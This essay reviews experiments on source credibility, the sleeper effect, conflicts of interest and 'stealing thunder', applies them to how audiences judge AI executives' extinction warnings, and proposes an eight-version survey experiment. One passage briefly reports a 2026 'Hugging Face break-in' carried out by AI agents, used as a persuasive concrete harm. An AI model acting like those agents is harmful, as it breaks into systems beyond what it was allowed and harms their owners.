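The experiments so far varied what people read but mostly did not vary who was speaking. In the classic study of speakers, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on four questions of the day, including whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read that the same article came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

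Immediately after reading, a net 23% of opinions had moved towards the article's position when students trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they did not. Students remembered the facts equally well in both cases. Trusted sources did not have this advantage on every topic. On whether television would close cinemas, a film gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine.

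Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, with figures of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the delayed gain for a distrusted source the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember an argument for longer than they remember to connect it with its source.

On this evidence, an AI chief executive should persuade few distrustful people at first and more of them a month later. But Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source restored the gap between trusted and distrusted sources, and executives who are in the news every week provide constant reminders. Pratkanis and colleagues found in 1988 that this delayed gain, the sleeper effect, was reliable when people learned about the source after reading the message. Headlines about AI warnings usually put the company's name first, so any delayed gain is probably small.

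The comparison is also imperfect because Oppenheimer was both more expert and more trusted than Pravda. People tend to see AI executives as expert but not trustworthy, and Hovland and Weiss's results don't show which of the two would matter more.

### Arguing against one's own interest

A speaker with a terrible reputation can still be convincing. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The speaker argued for giving prosecutors either more power or less. The criminal had little success arguing for less, but when he argued for more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

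An executive who asks for limits on his own products appears to argue against his own interest, like the criminal who asks for tougher prosecutors. If readers see it that way, Amodei should persuade even people who dislike him, while Zuckerberg and Huang should get little credit for saying that no industry-wide slowdown is needed, because that position suits their companies.

The experiment is hard to apply to Amodei's warnings because readers may disagree about what he wants from them, whereas everyone knows what a criminal wants from prosecutors. It suggests more clearly that his offer to let outside evaluators inspect Anthropic should persuade more people of his good faith than his prediction that AI will soon build its successors.

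*Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) explains why the same words can have such different effects depending on the speaker. Listeners use what they know about a speaker to predict what he will say. They may expect a knowledge bias, meaning that his background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, or a reporting bias, meaning that he has a reason to hide what he thinks. If he says what they expected, they attribute it to the bias and discount it, but if he says the opposite, they conclude that the facts were strong enough to overcome the bias.

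In one experiment, subjects read a speech that favoured protecting the environment over business interests. The speech was more persuasive when the speaker had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience than when he seemed to be an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists.

The weight an audience gives an AI executive's warning therefore depends on what it expected the executive to say. People who assume that technology bosses praise their products will find a warning surprising and give it more weight, but people who have read about "doom marketing" will see another warning as what they would expect from an AI company. A journalist who uses the commercial-motive frame can therefore weaken the next warning without disputing its facts. Repetition may have the same effect, because people who have heard an executive give many warnings are no longer surprised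 by another, even if it is sincere.

The two kinds of bias also correspond to different criticisms of Amodei. David Sacks, who called the safety warnings a pretext, suspected a reporting bias, while Dave Karpf, who thinks Amodei is sincere but mistaken, suspects a knowledge bias. Giving up revenue would be a good answer to Sacks's criticism, but it would not address Karpf's.

### Companies as research partners

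More recent experiments have measured how much a company's involvement hurts credibility. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 participants about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fat are unhealthy. They varied who would carry it out, using every possible combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. Participants rated how fair the research would be on a scale from 1 to 7.

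| Partners in the trans fat study | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 |
| Kellogg's with all three others | 4.56 |
| Purdue and the CDC | 4.86 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 |
| Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.48 |

Overall, adding Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points. In a second experiment, with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, the drop was 0.73 points. People who thought the research less fair were also less willing to use it and less likely to want the government to listen to it. Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's because people in a pre-test liked it better than similar companies, so a company with a worse reputation might lower perceived fairness more.

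Kellogg's was rated higher with three independent partners than alone, but every partnership with Kellogg's was rated below every partnership without it. When Besley and colleagues asked another 222 people to explain their views, about 30% of those who had read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check. By analogy, under Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, an outside evaluator such as METR may make people trust Anthropic's account of its models more, but less than they would trust METR working without the company. The comparison is rough, because each combination had only 26 to 44 participants.

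The results of Besley and colleagues don't show that people would distrust a company's warnings in the same way. Participants rated the Kellogg's partnership before it had found anything. They expected the company to make trans fats look harmless, and some compared it to the tobacco industry. If Kellogg's had then announced that trans fats were dangerous, the theory of Eagly and colleagues predicts that its name would have made the finding more convincing. Besley and colleagues left the effect of a study's findings to future research. Their results are therefore a better guide to how people will respond when an AI company rates its own models as safe than when it warns of danger.

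They also reviewed earlier experiments on disclosing financial conflicts of interest. Readers who were told that industry paid for a study rated it lower and trusted the researchers less, and a larger financial stake reduced trust further. But knowing about such conflicts did not make patients much less willing to join a clinical trial. A news report that mentions Anthropic's share offering should therefore reduce trust in the company, but readers might support a slowdown about as much as they would have without the mention.

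### Admitting bad news first

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. In 1993, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that mock jurors were less inclined to convict a defendant when his own lawyer mentioned his criminal record than when the prosecutor brought it up.

The tactic also works for organisations. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people thought a company more credible and its crisis less serious when the company announced the crisis itself than when someone else did.

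This second effect helps most companies but is a problem for an AI company that wants to warn the public. When Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had had its own incidents, the admission may have made him more believable but also made the incidents seem less worrying. A company that wants the public to take an incident seriously might do better to let an outside investigator report it.

Dolnik, Case and Williams found in 2003 that stealing thunder stopped helping when the opposing lawyer told jurors it was a tactic. Critics who call an AI company's confessions marketing are doing much the same thing as that lawyer, and they may succeed whether or not the confessions are sincere.

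### Experiments with messengers on AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and its source. They gave 2,142 Americans a text on how AI could save energy, a text on how much energy it uses, or no text. Each text cited either scientific work or a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. A Canadian public research council funded the study.

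| Message | Change when the text cited a scientist or scientific study | Change when it cited a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from one text to the other shifted people's responses by about 50 points, while changing the messenger shifted them by 2 points at most. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger made a clear difference only to whether people preferred a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

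The experiment shows that a small difference in authority matters little when nobody raises the question of motive. This result doesn't mean people are indifferent to who warns them about AI. The texts differed by only a few words, and neither the scientist nor the journalist had anything obvious to gain, unlike an executive with shares to sell.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read a passage by Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, or Bill Joy, a software pioneer who warned about new technologies in 2000. A comparison group read a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Because each author made a different argument, any difference between the passages' effects could be due to the argument or the author.

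*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. The survey separated message from messenger by showing people quotations without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 38% agreed with Altman that AI would greatly improve life through faster scientific progress. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to a random half of the sample, they could have measured how much Altman's name raised or lowered agreement. That still would not have shown how people respond to his warnings, because the quotation was a promise.

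Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), conducted between March 23 and April 3, quoted Musk on the existential danger of AI and asked people to respond in their own words. The warning resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Since everyone saw Musk's name, the result can't show whether the warning would have been better received without it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest test of the 2026 executives as messengers. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. In late July, Engagious played conservatives and liberals a script that told them to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about those risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

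By the second round in August, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out. Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of what the agents had done, and reported a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real to them. This fits the finding by Trippenbach and colleagues that people respond to concrete harms, and it suggests that an extinction warning may be more persuasive with an example.

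However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It used focus groups rather than random assignment, and its summary names no sponsor. The break-in was probably more persuasive than the three executives, but the tests can't show by how much, or whether the executives' names had done any harm in July.

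A search for experiments from 2025 or 2026 that randomly varied whether a risk warning came from an AI company or executive found none.

### A design that would test the question

Researchers could fill that gap with one short news article in eight versions. It would report a single warning and vary three things:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the warning | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Yoshua Bengio, a university professor |
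| The share offering | The article doesn't mention it | Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November |
| A costly commitment | The article doesn't mention one | Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

The one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023 would be a convenient warning because Amodei and Bengio both signed it, and researchers could truthfully attribute it to either man. It also contains no request, so readers would judge the danger separately from any policy.

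The sentences about Anthropic should appear in Bengio's versions too, even though they aren't about him. If the share offering makes readers believe Amodei less but doesn't change how much they believe Bengio, they would be discounting Amodei's warning because of his motive. If it makes them believe both men less, they may be treating it as a sign that investors, who have looked closely at the company, are not worried. Similarly, readers who find Bengio more convincing after learning that Anthropic has slowed down are treating the delay as evidence of danger, while those who change their minds only about Amodei are treating it as evidence of his sincerity.

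After reading, participants should rate the danger, Amodei's or Bengio's honesty and knowledge, and their own support for a coordinated slowdown. They should also answer a separate question about whether the speaker's organisation should help write the rules.

Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Eight groups of that size make 3,152 people. The main comparison is whether the share offering hurts Amodei more than Bengio. It pools the versions with and without the delay, leaving four groups of 788. In standard deviations, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is

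$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{4}{788}}\approx 0.2$$

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80% power. Whether the delay makes up for the share offering in Amodei's case is harder to establish, because only his four groups of 394 can answer it. The effect would have to be about 0.28.

A week before the experiment, researchers should ask the same people whether warnings about AI help or hurt the companies that issue them. Asking on the same day would make everyone think about motives. Eagly and colleagues' theory predicts that Amodei will be most persuasive among those who answer "hurt". Four weeks after the experiment, researchers should ask about the danger again and remind a random half of the participants who gave the warning. If Amodei's warning has become more persuasive only among people who got no reminder, his name was reducing its effect.
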